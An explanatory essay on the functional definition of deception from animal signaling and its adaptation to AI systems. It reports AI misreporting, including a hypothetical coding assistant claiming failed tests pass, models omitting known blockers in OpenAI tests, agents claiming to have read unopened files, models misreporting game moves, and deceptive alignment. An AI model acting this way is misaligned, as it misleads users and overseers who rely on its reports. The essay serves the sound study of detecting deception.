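# Searcy and Nowicki's functional definition of deception and its use for AI systems

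## What the definition says and why it leaves out intention

Functional deception is deception defined by a signal's effects, whether or not the signaler intends or believes anything. The idea comes from the study of animal behaviour. The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave it a short and widely used definition in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). Roughly, one animal deceives another when it sends a false signal and gains from the other's response. AI researchers have since borrowed the definition because they can apply it to a language model without first settling whether the model has beliefs or intentions.

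Searcy and Nowicki wanted to explain why animals respond to one another's signals at all, since many signals pass between animals whose interests conflict. A courting male could gain by exaggerating his quality, a rival by exaggerating its readiness to fight, and a chick by begging harder than its hunger warrants. Early students of animal behaviour often assumed that behaviour evolves for the good of the group or the species, so honest signaling seemed natural to them. Most biologists now hold that natural selection acts mainly on individuals, which makes honest signaling harder to explain. Signalers should mislead whenever they benefit from it, and receivers should stop responding to signals that carry no useful information. Signalers would then gain nothing by signaling, and signaling should disappear, yet animals signal all the time.

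Honesty can benefit even selfish signalers. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that costly signals can be honest ones, and later models made the idea precise. In the simplest version, which Searcy and Nowicki present as a graph, every male gains the same amount from a display of a given intensity, but the cost rises faster with intensity for a weak male than for a strong one. Each male does best at the intensity where benefit exceeds cost by the most. This intensity is higher for the strong male, so a female can judge a male's quality from his display. In begging, the cost of a cry can be the same for all chicks, while a hungry chick gains more from each extra cry. Neither mechanism has to produce perfect honesty, so some deception can remain.

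### Reliable signals

Searcy and Nowicki start from the biologist Daniel Otte's 1974 definition of "signal": a trait that natural selection shaped or maintained because it conveys information to other organisms and so benefits the animal that has it. Otte excluded the chemicals in human sweat that attract mosquitoes, because they convey information but don't benefit the person sweating. He also excluded body size, which rivals may well assess but which did not evolve for that purpose. Searcy and Nowicki count the length of a bird's tail as a signal if selection has made the tail longer than is best for flying because the extra length influences receivers.

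A signal is reliable, on their definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. Some feature of the signal, which may be just its presence or absence, correlates consistently with an attribute of the signaler or its surroundings.
2. Receivers benefit from having information about that attribute.

The definition needs the second condition because a signal can correlate with many things. Larger male frogs have deeper croaks, so a biologist can measure how reliably pitch indicates size. But females may care about age, which is correlated with size. Searcy and Nowicki admit that nobody can be certain what the female needs to know. The best available evidence is how much she benefits from her choice of mate. If females do better by mating with larger males but no better by mating with older ones, size is probably the attribute that matters.

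The correlation will never be perfect, because signalers make mistakes and so do the people measuring them. Searcy and Nowicki therefore borrow a standard from earlier theorists, who call a signal "honest on average" if it is informative enough, often enough, that the receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it. They concede that biologists will find this hard to check in practice. The standard is also deliberately weak. In a later encyclopedia chapter, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, Searcy and Nowicki (2019) point out that signals can be reliable on average and still leave room for some deception, which researchers have observed in aggression, courtship, begging and warnings about predators.

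### From a false signal to a deceptive one

The simplest course would be to call any unreliable signal deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki instead build on a definition from 1986 by Robert Mitchell, who studied deception across species. For Mitchell, deception occurs when three things are true:

1. A signaler produces something, Y, and a receiver picks it up.
2. The receiver's response would be appropriate if Y meant X.
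3. X is false on this occasion.

In the case of an alarm call, Y is the call and X is the presence of a predator. A bird in a feeding flock might mistake a falling branch for a hawk and call. The whole flock, including the caller, would then flee and lose a minute's feeding. All three of Mitchell's conditions would hold, because the receivers registered a call and responded as they should if a hawk were near, but there was no hawk. The same conditions would hold if another bird called when there was no hawk, stayed where it was, and ate the food the others had abandoned. Mitchell himself recognized that his definition cannot separate deception from error.

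Searcy and Nowicki repair it with one addition, in the second condition. On their definition, deception occurs when:

1. A signaler produces something, Y, and a receiver picks it up.
2. The receiver's response (a) benefits the signaler and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Part (a), the benefit clause, requires that the signaler benefit. Searcy and Nowicki call a false signal that doesn't benefit the signaler an error. The bird that mistook a branch for a hawk gained nothing when the flock fled, so its call was an error. The bird that stayed to eat did gain, so its call was deceptive.

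Mitchell disliked the notion of benefit. He thought people had carried it over from human affairs, with an observer deciding what is good for an animal. Searcy and Nowicki reply that the word has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology: an animal benefits from an action if the action increases its fitness, meaning the representation of its genes in later generations. In this sense an oak tree can benefit as well as a person can, and we can identify the benefit without guessing what the organism wants.

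The benefit clause does not rule out every honest mistake. A bird might mistake a branch for a hawk, give an alarm call, and happen to benefit because its neighbours dropped their food. If the definition is applied to individual calls, this mistake counts as deception. The clause classifies false signals by their outcomes, which are only a rough guide to whether a signal was a mistake or a trick. Field researchers tend to rule out mistakes separately, as in the capuchin study below.

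Part (b) relies on what a signal means, which for an alarm call has to be inferred. Searcy and Nowicki infer that the call means "predator" from two observations made over many calls. Signalers usually call when a predator is present, and receivers respond by fleeing, which is appropriate if a predator is present. In *Altruistic Deception*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2019) objects that the clause's wording is far too permissive. Fleeing would also be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming, but a call shouldn't count as deceptive merely because there are no poachers. The objection holds against the clause as written. It is weaker if the call's meaning must also fit the observed correlation between calls and predators, because callers do not usually call when poachers arrive. But that correlation appears in the book's discussion of Mitchell and not in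 the definition, so anyone who applies the definition has to supply it.

### Why intention drops out

Other writers count behaviour as deception only if the deceiver intends the receiver to form a false belief. In 1996 the biologist Marc Hauser called this "intentional deception", and he called behaviour that has the effects of deception, whether or not the deceiver intends them, "functional deception". Searcy and Nowicki's definition is functional.

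Searcy and Nowicki leave out intention mainly because they want to know how natural selection makes communication honest or dishonest, and for that purpose they call the question of mental states "largely irrelevant". Selection acts on how behavior affects survival and reproduction. A false alarm takes the same effort and wins the caller the same food whether or not the caller can form an intention, and the receiver wastes the same effort fleeing whether or not it can form a belief. Another reason to leave out intentions and beliefs is that they are hard to measure in animals. Searcy and Nowicki applaud researchers who study deception to learn about animal minds, but say that their own interests lie elsewhere. They don't claim that animals lack intentions or that intentions never matter.

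The resulting category is broad. *Catch me if you can*, a study of evasive behaviour in wild mice, summarizes Mitchell's four levels of deception. The lowest is fixed mimicry, such as daisies whose petal spots look like female flies and attract males that then carry pollen. The second is innate responses to a particular stimulus, the third is deceptive behaviour that an animal has learned because it was rewarded, and the fourth is behaviour that an animal performs in order to deceive. A functional definition can include cases from every level, provided that there is a false signal and a benefit.

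### Silence, and harm to the receiver

Searcy and Nowicki do draw a line at withholding, the failure to send a signal that the receiver would expect in the circumstances. Hauser had argued that an animal deceives if it stays silent where its kind typically calls, and profits by its silence. Searcy and Nowicki answer that this has little application to fights or courtship, where neither party expects cooperation from the other. Even among cooperating animals they find it doubtful. Imagine an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. Its call correlates consistently with something receivers benefit from knowing, so the call is reliable. Receivers would be better off still if they heard about the small finds, but the animal has broken no convention by keeping those to itself. (The version of the definition for AI systems amends this point.)

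The definition requires the signaler to benefit, but the receiver may lose, gain or do neither. People often describe the definition as though it also required harm to the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in their philosophical paper *Deception*, list Searcy and Nowicki among biologists who require the receiver to do worse than it could have done, then correct this in a footnote. The mistake is easy to make because the receiver does lose something in the standard examples, as when it runs from a predator that isn't there and misses a meal.

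Some other biological definitions require harm to the receiver. Birch quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper's 2003 definition, on which deception can arise when the receiver's usual response "benefits the sender at the receiver's expense". The philosopher Brian Skyrms also included harm to the receiver in his 2010 definition. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, describe functional deception as the use of a signal where the receiver's regular response is maladaptive, and so harmful to the receiver. Birch explains that biologists who do not want to describe an animal's call as true or false need another way to distinguish deceptive calls from ordinary ones, and they can use harm to the receiver. Searcy and Nowicki use falsehood instead, in their third condition, so their definition does not need to include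 harm.

### Why receivers go on responding

A receiver can lose every time a signaler deceives it and still do well to keep responding. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 30% of alarm calls are true. Fleeing gains the receiver 10 units of fitness when a predator is there, compared with staying put, and costs it 1 unit when there is none. The average gain from fleeing at every call is then

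0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3

units per call. Ignoring every call gains 0. The receiver should flee, although seven calls in ten are false. With these payoffs, fleeing pays as long as more than one call in eleven is true, so false calls could make up about 90% of the total before receivers did better to ignore them. Change the cost of a needless flight from 1 to 5, and the average falls to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. At that price receivers should stop responding, and the false callers lose their audience.

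This calculation comes out the same whether the false calls are errors or deceptions. Deception can therefore go unnoticed among honest mistakes, which are common in nature. The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none* reports that over half of the flights of greylag goose flocks happen with no predator nearby, and that the false alarm rate exceeds 70% in the Guianan cock-of-the-rock, a South American bird. These figures are for false alarms in general, which the article treats as mistakes, so they don't show how common deceit is, but they do suggest that the 70% in the example is plausible. Needless flights also use energy and make animals miss feeding, sleep and mating, according to Gray and Webster's review, *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals*.

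A receiver that could tell true calls from false would do even better, gaining 0.3 × 10 = 3 units per call in the example instead of 2.3. Selection should favour receivers that can make the distinction, so deceivers are always at some risk of losing their advantage.

### False alarms among capuchin monkeys

Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, looked for functional deception in a wild group of tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. The group had 23 to 28 members during the study and a strict ranking in which dominant monkeys push subordinates off good food. Wheeler hung wooden platforms, a metre square, from tree branches and baited them with pieces of banana. He varied the number of platforms from one to six and the number of bananas from two to thirty. He and other observers each followed one monkey at a time until the food was gone. The study included 321 of these experiments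 and 499 follows, totalling about 45 hours of observation.

Wheeler studied the "hiccup", a call that capuchins give in quick bursts when they detect a cat or a snake. He counted a burst as a deceptive alarm only if he could exclude the other likely explanations. There had to be no predator, nor anything the caller could reasonably have mistaken for one. The caller must not have fled, begun scanning the ground or been under attack, and no other monkey could have called in the previous minute. Excluding callers under attack was cautious, since their hiccups often end the attack and may be deceptive too. Of the 60 urgent bursts, 25 met all these conditions.

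Subordinates gave 24 of the 25 deceptive alarms. Among the monkeys with at least 20 follows each, seven of eight subordinates gave a deceptive alarm during their first 20 follows, and none of the four dominants did. This is expected if the calls serve to get food, because a dominant can simply take it. Most callers also called more often when the bananas were on three platforms or fewer, where dominants could monopolize them. The caller was within two metres of a baited platform in 20 of the 25 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance, given how much time callers spent that close. Contrary to one prediction, the monkeys did not call more when there was less food.

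In 10 of the 25 false alarms, at least one nearby monkey fled. In seven of those, the caller probably got more food as a result, either by climbing onto the platform as others jumped off or by staying on it while they left. Wheeler calls all 25 alarms functionally deceptive. Applied to each call separately, Searcy and Nowicki's definition fits only those seven, because in the other 18 no response benefited the caller. All 25 fit only if the benefit clause is applied to the practice of false calling and that practice benefits callers on average. The benefit was also measured in bananas. Nobody measured the callers' fitness, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that more food led to more descendants.

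Wheeler and Hammerschmidt report that capuchins ignore more of these alarm calls during competition for food than at other times. They chiefly do so by running away less; they still look around about as often, which doesn't require leaving the platform. The listeners do not seem to distinguish false alarms from real ones by sound, because recordings of both drew as many reactions when no food was at stake. Golden snub-nosed monkeys may behave differently. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, also found evidence of deceptive alarms, but these monkeys responded more often when competition was high, and the researchers saw no direct evidence that listeners used a counter-strategy.

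Wheeler left open whether the capuchins mean to deceive. A caller might understand what its rivals will believe. It might instead have called once near food, seen the others run, and learned that calling brings bananas. Or the stress of competition might trigger the call in low-ranking monkeys. The call would clear the platform in each case, so Wheeler could classify the calls as functionally deceptive without choosing among these explanations.

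Later work has narrowed the choice a little. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014), in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*, measured stress hormones in the monkeys' droppings and found that levels were no higher when a monkey gave a false alarm than when it did not. They thought a learned association was the most likely cognitive explanation. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues, in *Feeling anxious?*, then used self-scratching as a sign of anxiety, because stress hormones may be a poor measure of it. Their results suggest that a capuchin has to be anxious to give a false alarm, but that anxiety alone does not explain which monkeys call or when, so some kind of decision may be involved.

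## Adapting the definition to an AI system

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at Google's DeepMind applied Searcy and Nowicki's definition to AI with one small change. The paper is about language agents, meaning machine learning systems that act only by producing text. It focuses on AI that deceives a human because of something it learned in training, without any human intending it to, and leaves aside people who use AI to deceive others.

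One invented case can illustrate all their choices. A programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant edits the code and runs the project's tests, three of which fail. It then reports that all tests pass, and the programmer approves the work. The company that built the assistant had trained it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for some of them. The company gave the reward whenever a user approved the assistant's work.

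The report meets every condition of the definition. The user registers the report (Y) and approves the work. This approval benefits the assistant, if reward counts as a benefit, and would be appropriate if the report meant that all tests pass (X). Three tests fail, so X is false.

The definition of a reliable signal also applies to AI systems. The assistant's reports are reliable if they consistently correlate with the test results and the user benefits from knowing those results. Kenton and colleagues let the system's designer decide what counts as consistent, and mention the "honest on average" standard as one option. Like Searcy and Nowicki, they don't call every unreliable signal deceptive. For example, if the assistant correctly says that a file has 212 lines and the user has no use for that fact, the remark is unreliable because the user doesn't benefit from it, but it isn't deceptive.

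### Intention, silence and white lies

Kenton and colleagues do not require the assistant to intend anything because, they say, intent is difficult to ascribe to existing systems and may stay difficult to ascribe to future ones. Asking the assistant what it was trying to do wouldn't help, since nobody would know whether to trust the answer. Searcy and Nowicki leave out intent mainly because natural selection acts on what signals do, and training is similar. A reward for approval strengthens whatever produced the approved report, whether that was a plan to mislead or a habit of ending on good news.

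Kenton and colleagues change the definition in only one way, by adding that what the receiver registers "may include the withholding of a signal". They count withholding by an AI because people, unlike animals in a fight or a courtship, want the other party to cooperate.

Suppose the assistant says only that the fix is ready for review, and the user assumes the tests passed and approves it. To apply the definition, we have to say what the assistant's silence about the tests meant. If the assistant has listed the failing tests after every earlier task, we can infer the meaning from correlation, as with alarm calls: silence means that no tests failed. But if the assistant has never mentioned a failing test, its silence doesn't correlate with whether the tests passed, so it has no meaning by this method. As a result, an assistant that hid its failures once after a long honest record would count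 as deceptive, but one that always hid them would not.

That is backwards for anyone who relies on the assistant. The appeal to cooperation suggests a better standard, on which a silence means what a user could reasonably infer from it if the assistant were cooperating. A programmer who asked for a working fix could reasonably expect to hear about three failing tests. This standard requires somebody to decide what a cooperative assistant should mention, because it can't mention everything. Explicit instructions make that decision easy. If the user asked for the test results, leaving them out is withholding on any view.

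The definition also covers white lies, because it has no condition about the receiver's welfare. Suppose the three failing tests were out of date and the fix was sound. The false report would still be deceptive, even though it saved the user a day of looking into the failures. Kenton and colleagues think this is right for AI. They would rather know when an AI's statements are untrue, even if the untruth helps someone, and they expect that the AI could usually have given the same help honestly. In this case, it could have reported the failures and explained that the tests were out of date. The benefit clause still applies, so a false report that helped the user but gained the assistant nothing would count as an error rather than deception.

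Suppose the company changes the training so that the assistant gets the reward only when its code passes a set of hidden tests, which it can neither see nor influence. The user's approval no longer affects the reward, so the same false report is now an error rather than deception. Kenton and colleagues want to distinguish the two because the remedies differ. An AI can make errors for many reasons, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all, but they may be able to prevent deception by changing what benefits the AI. The user is equally misled in both cases. A company that stops rewarding approval removes an incentive to make false reports, but it still has to check whether the reports have become true.

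### What benefits an AI

The benefit clause is the hardest part to adapt because Searcy and Nowicki could define benefit as fitness, and an AI model has no fitness in their sense. Kenton and colleagues offer two substitutes. One is the training objective, so that a response benefits the AI if it brings higher reward or lower loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The other is the objective the model seems to pursue, inferred from its behaviour in situations unlike those in training. They call this the mesa-objective, following Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and it may differ from the training objective.

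They see an advantage in using the training objective instead of biological fitness, because developers choose the objective and can measure it directly. Fitness is hard to measure, so Wheeler had to use bananas as a proxy.

However, a deployed model usually receives no reward. Its training is over, so the programmer's approval doesn't change it. Approval benefits the model only in the sense that training *would have* rewarded approval, whereas a bird that steals a meal actually gets more food. Sometimes a company collects users' approvals and trains on them later. Those approvals do act as a reward, but they shape a later version of the model rather than the one that made the report.

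"Would have rewarded" also does not specify which stage of training counts. A language model typically begins by learning to predict the next word in existing texts. Nothing a reader does in response can lower its loss on those texts. Under this objective, no response benefits the model, so all its falsehoods are errors, even a fluent imitation of a swindler. Developers then usually add further stages, which may reward answers that people like or tasks that the model completes. If one stage rewarded approval and another penalized false reports, whether a reader's response benefits the model depends on how one weighs the stages.

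The definition is also harder to apply if no user took part in training. Suppose a scoring program gave more reward to the assistant's reports of success. The program was then the receiver, and the assistant gained from the program's response. Whether the assistant also gains from the programmer's response months later depends on whether we treat the programmer as a substitute for the program.

The inferred objective avoids these questions about the past. Suppose the assistant reports failures accurately when its output goes to a log that nobody reads, but hides them when a person is about to review the work. The simplest description of this behaviour may be that the assistant pursues approval, though we needn't suppose that it wants approval as a person would. Elsewhere in the paper, Kenton and colleagues adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. On this view,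 an objective needn't correspond to anything physical inside the system, provided that treating the system as pursuing it predicts its behaviour well.

This reading requires the assistant to have a goal. That is more than the reading based on the training objective requires, but less than intentional deception requires, because the assistant may pursue approval without intending the user to believe anything. The main difficulty is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. An assistant that tries to finish quickly might hide failures from reviewers just as one that seeks approval might, since reviewers who hear of failures ask for more work. The reasoning can also become circular. If the only evidence that the assistant pursues approval is that it made false reports and users approved, almost any false report will count as benefiting it, so the evidence for the goal has to come from other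 behaviour.

The two readings can give opposite verdicts on the same false report:

| Training rewarded | The assistant appears to pursue | Verdict by training objective | Verdict by inferred objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | User approval | Deception | Deception |
| User approval | Working code | Deception | Error |
| Passing hidden tests | User approval | Error | Deception |
| Passing hidden tests | Working code | Error | Error |

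If an assistant appears to pursue working code but reports success when tests fail, it has probably misread the results. If training rewarded approval, judging benefit by the training objective would still count this mistake as deception. The original definition likewise counts a bird's false alarm as deception if the bird mistook a branch for a hawk and happened to get a meal by calling.

The opposite disagreement is more worrying. If training rewarded only hidden tests but the assistant has come to pursue approval, all its false reports count as errors under the training objective, even if they regularly win approval. Kenton and colleagues single out a related danger, deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as if it pursued the training objective only to achieve a different objective of its own. Once such a model is in use, its falsehoods may serve its own objective but not the training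 objective. Anyone worried about such models needs the inferred objective, even though inferring it involves guesswork. The training objective is more useful to a developer deciding which rewards to change.

### Comparing beliefs instead of facts

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, also set out a functional definition. In their version a signaler sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

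1. The receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain, which may be indirect or come much later.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for limits on the receiver's powers of reasoning.
3. The receiver's belief does not match the signaler's belief, whether or not it matches the facts.

The first condition is looser than Searcy and Nowicki's. Suppose the programmer approves the work but a second reviewer rejects it, and the assistant's reward depends on both. The programmer's response brought no benefit, so the original definition, applied to this one report, makes the report an error. For Chen and colleagues, the potential benefit is enough. Their condition suits people who want to catch deception before it succeeds. But almost any false statement could benefit an AI, if only because a satisfied user may come back, and Chen and colleagues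 give continued usage as an example of a benefit. This condition alone would therefore leave few false statements as errors, and the survey adds further markers to separate deception from hallucination, where a model makes up content.

The third condition changes more. Chen and colleagues use X for the receiver's belief, and compare it with what the signaler believes instead of with the facts. Two variants of the example come out differently as a result:

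- The assistant misreads the log, concludes that all tests pass, and says so. The user believes it and approves, and the assistant earns its reward. The original definition makes this deception. Chen and colleagues' does not, because the user and the assistant believe the same thing.
- The assistant reads an old log by mistake, concludes that three tests fail, and reports that all pass. In fact they do all pass. The original definition finds no deception, because the report is true. Chen and colleagues' does, because the user's true belief differs from the assistant's false one.

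Chen and colleagues' two verdicts are closer to how we would judge a person. In the first, they excuse an honest mistake, which the original benefit clause doesn't always allow. In the second, they fault an assistant that told the truth only by accident and might well say something false next time.

These verdicts depend on knowing what the assistant believes. Chen and colleagues say that their definition applies "regardless of mental-state analogues", and it does leave out intention, since none of the three conditions requires the assistant to want the user to be wrong. But the third condition compares two beliefs, and applying it requires establishing both, so it brings back one of the mental states that a functional definition was supposed to do without. A researcher might use a thin notion of belief and count whatever the assistant answers when it has nothing to gain as its belief. That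 would make the condition usable, but it would also reopen the question of whether such answers reveal what a model believes. Chen and colleagues are cautious about a similar inference, calling it uncertain whether a model's written reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

The survey's definition requires the receiver to have beliefs too, which makes it hard to apply to some of the survey's own cases. Chen and colleagues allow the receiver to be an evaluation system, and they count it as deception when a model alters the tests so that its code passes. But a testing program has no beliefs in any ordinary sense. Searcy and Nowicki's original definition is easier to apply here because it only requires the program to register a result and respond to it.

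The survey also doesn't always use the signaler's belief as the standard. Its definition of *sustained deception*, in which a series of signals gradually shapes what the receiver believes, compares the receiver's beliefs with the facts. Its summary of the definition of deception also refers to signals that induce false beliefs. Comparing with the facts throughout would fit the survey's stated aim better and remove the need to know what the assistant believes. The result would be close to Kenton and colleagues' definition, with a looser benefit clause.

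*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) drops the benefit clause and defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the coding assistant deceives if its false reports form a pattern and serve some end besides accuracy, even if no user's response ever benefits it. A single false report would not be enough. The definition does not require an AI to have literal beliefs or goals either, but someone applying it still has to work out from the system's behaviour which outcome it pursues, as with the inferred objective.

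### Unmentioned obstacles in OpenAI's tests

The withholding amendment can now be applied to a real case. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists the same finding among the highlights of OpenAI's safety report and describes the obstacles as "known". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops a piece of work. Whether the omissions are deception on Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on several further facts.

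The wording of the final reports matters. If a model wrote that it had finished the analysis when a missing file had prevented it, the report was false as written and the amendment isn't needed. If the model described what it had done but didn't mention the missing file, we have to know what the user would have expected to hear, which an instruction to report any problems would settle. It also matters whether the missing file still affected the result, because a model that found the same data elsewhere may have left the user with a true belief that the work was complete.

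The definition also requires the receiver to respond. A test may have no user to accept the work, and then the definition applies only if we ask what a user would have done with the report. A user would probably have accepted the incomplete work as complete.

The benefit is much harder to establish. By the training objective, leaving out the obstacle must have earned a report more reward because whoever judged it was readier to accept the work. OpenAI could investigate this by adding a sentence about the obstacle to some of the reports and scoring both versions as in training. By the inferred objective, the models must leave out obstacles mainly when doing so helps to get the work accepted. The higher rate of omission is not enough to establish either condition. OpenAI also says that the new models use fewer output tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, and a model that has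 learned to be brief might leave out obstacles along with other details. If training rewarded the brevity itself, the reward did not come from anyone's acceptance of the work, and the omissions would be errors by the training objective.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This is only weak evidence that the models lacked a clear idea of what to report, because a model that left out obstacles to win acceptance might also stop when told to.

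Chen and colleagues' definition would need different evidence. If the models knew about the obstacles in the ordinary sense, a user who believed there were none would believe something the models did not, which would meet the third condition. A potential gain would be easy to identify. The omissions look much more like deception on this definition, but only if encountering an obstacle is enough for a model to believe that it exists.

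Omissions of this kind are common in other companies' models too, if coding agents are a guide. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user, often claiming to have read everything. Runs whose reports overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. Users would therefore have lost by relying on these reports, but a loss to the receiver doesn't satisfy the benefit clause. NolanSmyth and colleagues would also have to show that the agents gained when someone accepted a review as complete.

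## Testing a language model against the definition

Coding agents that claim to have read files they never opened mislead their users, but nobody has shown that the agents gain by it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show why a falsehood that appears to benefit the model isn't enough to establish deception. A machine tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and one to decide whether it admits to this. In a quarter of its runs, the machine trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception for gain. But the second toss doesn't depend on whether the machine benefits from silence. To find out whether a model's falsehoods do depend on their benefit, a researcher has to change how much the model gains from them and see whether it tells more when it gains more.

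The following procedure applies Searcy and Nowicki's definition in this way:

1. Fix the signaler, the receiver and the message.
2. Establish what receivers take the message to mean.
3. Record the truth, and check that the model had the information to report it.
4. Name the benefit before seeing any results.
5. Vary the benefit and keep everything else the same.
6. Vary whether the message can still affect what the receiver does.
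7. Judge the false messages deceptive, errors or undecided.

The false messages are deceptive if the receiver's response brings the model the named benefit. If the model also sends more of them when they bring the benefit, and fewer when the receiver can no longer respond, the benefit is unlikely to be a coincidence. The messages are errors if no response could have brought the benefit. Other results leave the case undecided.

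A test can fail to meet the definition's first condition, that the model sends a signal. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote public announcements of what each of nine models would do in a game, so that every model would face the same choices, then let the models choose their moves in private. The models departed from the announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Because they had not sent the announcements themselves, they deceived nobody on Searcy and Nowicki's definition, though the figure may still indicate how ready they are to break promises.

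The truth can be hard to record. Suppose a model says that it has secretly chosen a number from 1 to 10, and later says that the number was 7. Shkolnikov points out that it may never have chosen one. A researcher can run the game many times with no randomness until the last question, so that the model is in the same state each time, and then allow randomness in the final answer. If the answers differ, the model had not chosen any of them beforehand, so there was no secret number for it to misreport. A safer test uses recorded facts, such as the contents of a test log or a move in a game.

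### Misreported moves in two-player games

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, carried out most of this procedure. Like Searcy and Nowicki, they start from Mitchell's definition and add the requirement that the signaler benefits. They tested 18 models in games where two players each choose a move and the model can send the other player a message in its own words. The rules don't require the model to tell the truth.

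In a simple invented game, a model could benefit from sending a false message. The model and another player each pick A or B. The model wins a point if the picks differ, and the other player wins a point if they match. Suppose the model writes "I'm picking A" but picks B. If the other player believes the message and picks A, the model wins. The message has its plain English meaning, and the record of the game shows whether it was true.

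Taylor and Bergen compared a competitive game with a cooperative one and one without payoffs. They also varied whether the message came before or after the other player's choice. Each model played 144 trials per condition. They preregistered their plans before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient benefit afterwards. The labelers who decided whether a message misreported the model's move did not know which condition it came from. Their agreement was 0.898 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

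Eleven of the 18 models misreported their move more often in the competitive game than in the game without payoffs. Eleven also did so more often when the message came before the other player's choice. Only four misreported more in the competitive game than in the cooperative one.

These invented counts for a single model show how the comparisons work:

| Game | Message sent | Misreports in 144 trials |
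|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Before the other player's choice | 72 (50%) |
| Competitive | After the other player's choice | 36 (25%) |
| Cooperative | Before the other player's choice | 54 (37.5%) |
| No payoffs | Before the other player's choice | 36 (25%) |

The 36 misreports in the game without payoffs are errors, because there were no points to win. The 36 that came too late to influence anyone are also errors. If the model makes errors equally often in the competitive game, they account for half of its 72 misreports there and the payoffs account for the other half, but we can't tell which messages are the errors. If we apply the definition to each message, all 72 count as deceptive, including the errors, as long as the other player responded in a way that benefited the model. The rise from 36 to 72 is the relevant evidence if we apply the definition to the model's practice instead.

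Testing 18 models makes it likely that some will show a difference by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, about one of the 18 will do so. Holm's correction allows for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. In the invented example, the gap between 72 and 54 would pass an ordinary test, since the probability of it arising by chance is about 0.03. With a Holm correction across 18 models, that probability would have to be below 0.003 for the strongest result.

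After this correction, Taylor and Bergen found a significant effect of the payoffs in four models: Claude Opus 3, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen 3 30B Thinking. Before the correction, 11 of the 18 results were positive, far more than chance would produce, so the payoffs probably affected some of the other models too. The experiment isn't enough to identify them with confidence.

Misreports in the cooperative game are harder to interpret. A model might announce the cooperative move and then make a safer one in case its partner does not cooperate. That misreport may benefit the model as well, so if a model misreports equally often in both games, its misreports are not necessarily errors.

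Taylor and Bergen assumed the receiver's response instead of measuring it, so they did not show that a false message benefits the model. In the invented game, an opponent who knows the payoffs has good reason to ignore the message, in which case a false message wins nothing. The benefit also consists of points named in a prompt, which may not correspond to anything that training rewarded, although a model that misreports more when points are at stake behaves as if it were pursuing them. Shkolnikov adds that giving a character an objective in a prompt does not make that objective the model's own.

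Researchers can avoid that objection by setting the model no goal. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) look for deception that models start by themselves on harmless prompts. As Shkolnikov describes the method, they ask the model whether one party can contact another under given rules, and treat lopsided errors as a sign of a hidden preference. But without a set goal, the researchers cannot name a benefit in advance. The functional definition leaves the case undecided unless someone can say what the model gains when a user believes the wrong answer.

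### Telling deception from hallucination

Models often make things up, and the survey *AI Deception* separates three cases that an invented reference can illustrate. A model without access to the literature may make up a reference because it has nothing better to offer, which is an error. If a user happens to like the reference and rates the answer highly, the survey still treats it as an error, because the benefit was accidental. The survey calls it deception when a model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions.

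Chen and colleagues propose three observable markers of deception, each of which corresponds to part of the procedure:

- The signal tracks its payoff: the model sends it more often when it is worth more. Varying the benefit tests this.
- The signal recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time. Repeated trials test for recurrence, and the final judgment should rest on them and not on one striking transcript.
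- The signal has a causal effect on the receiver's belief and action, and through them on the benefit. Varying whether the message can affect the receiver tests part of this.

Repeated false statements are weak evidence of deception by themselves, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it reliably without gaining anything. Taylor and Bergen's 144 trials can show that a model keeps misreporting its move, but only the comparison between games shows whether the payoffs affect the misreporting. The trials also can't show the habit growing stronger unless researchers repeat them on successive versions of a model.

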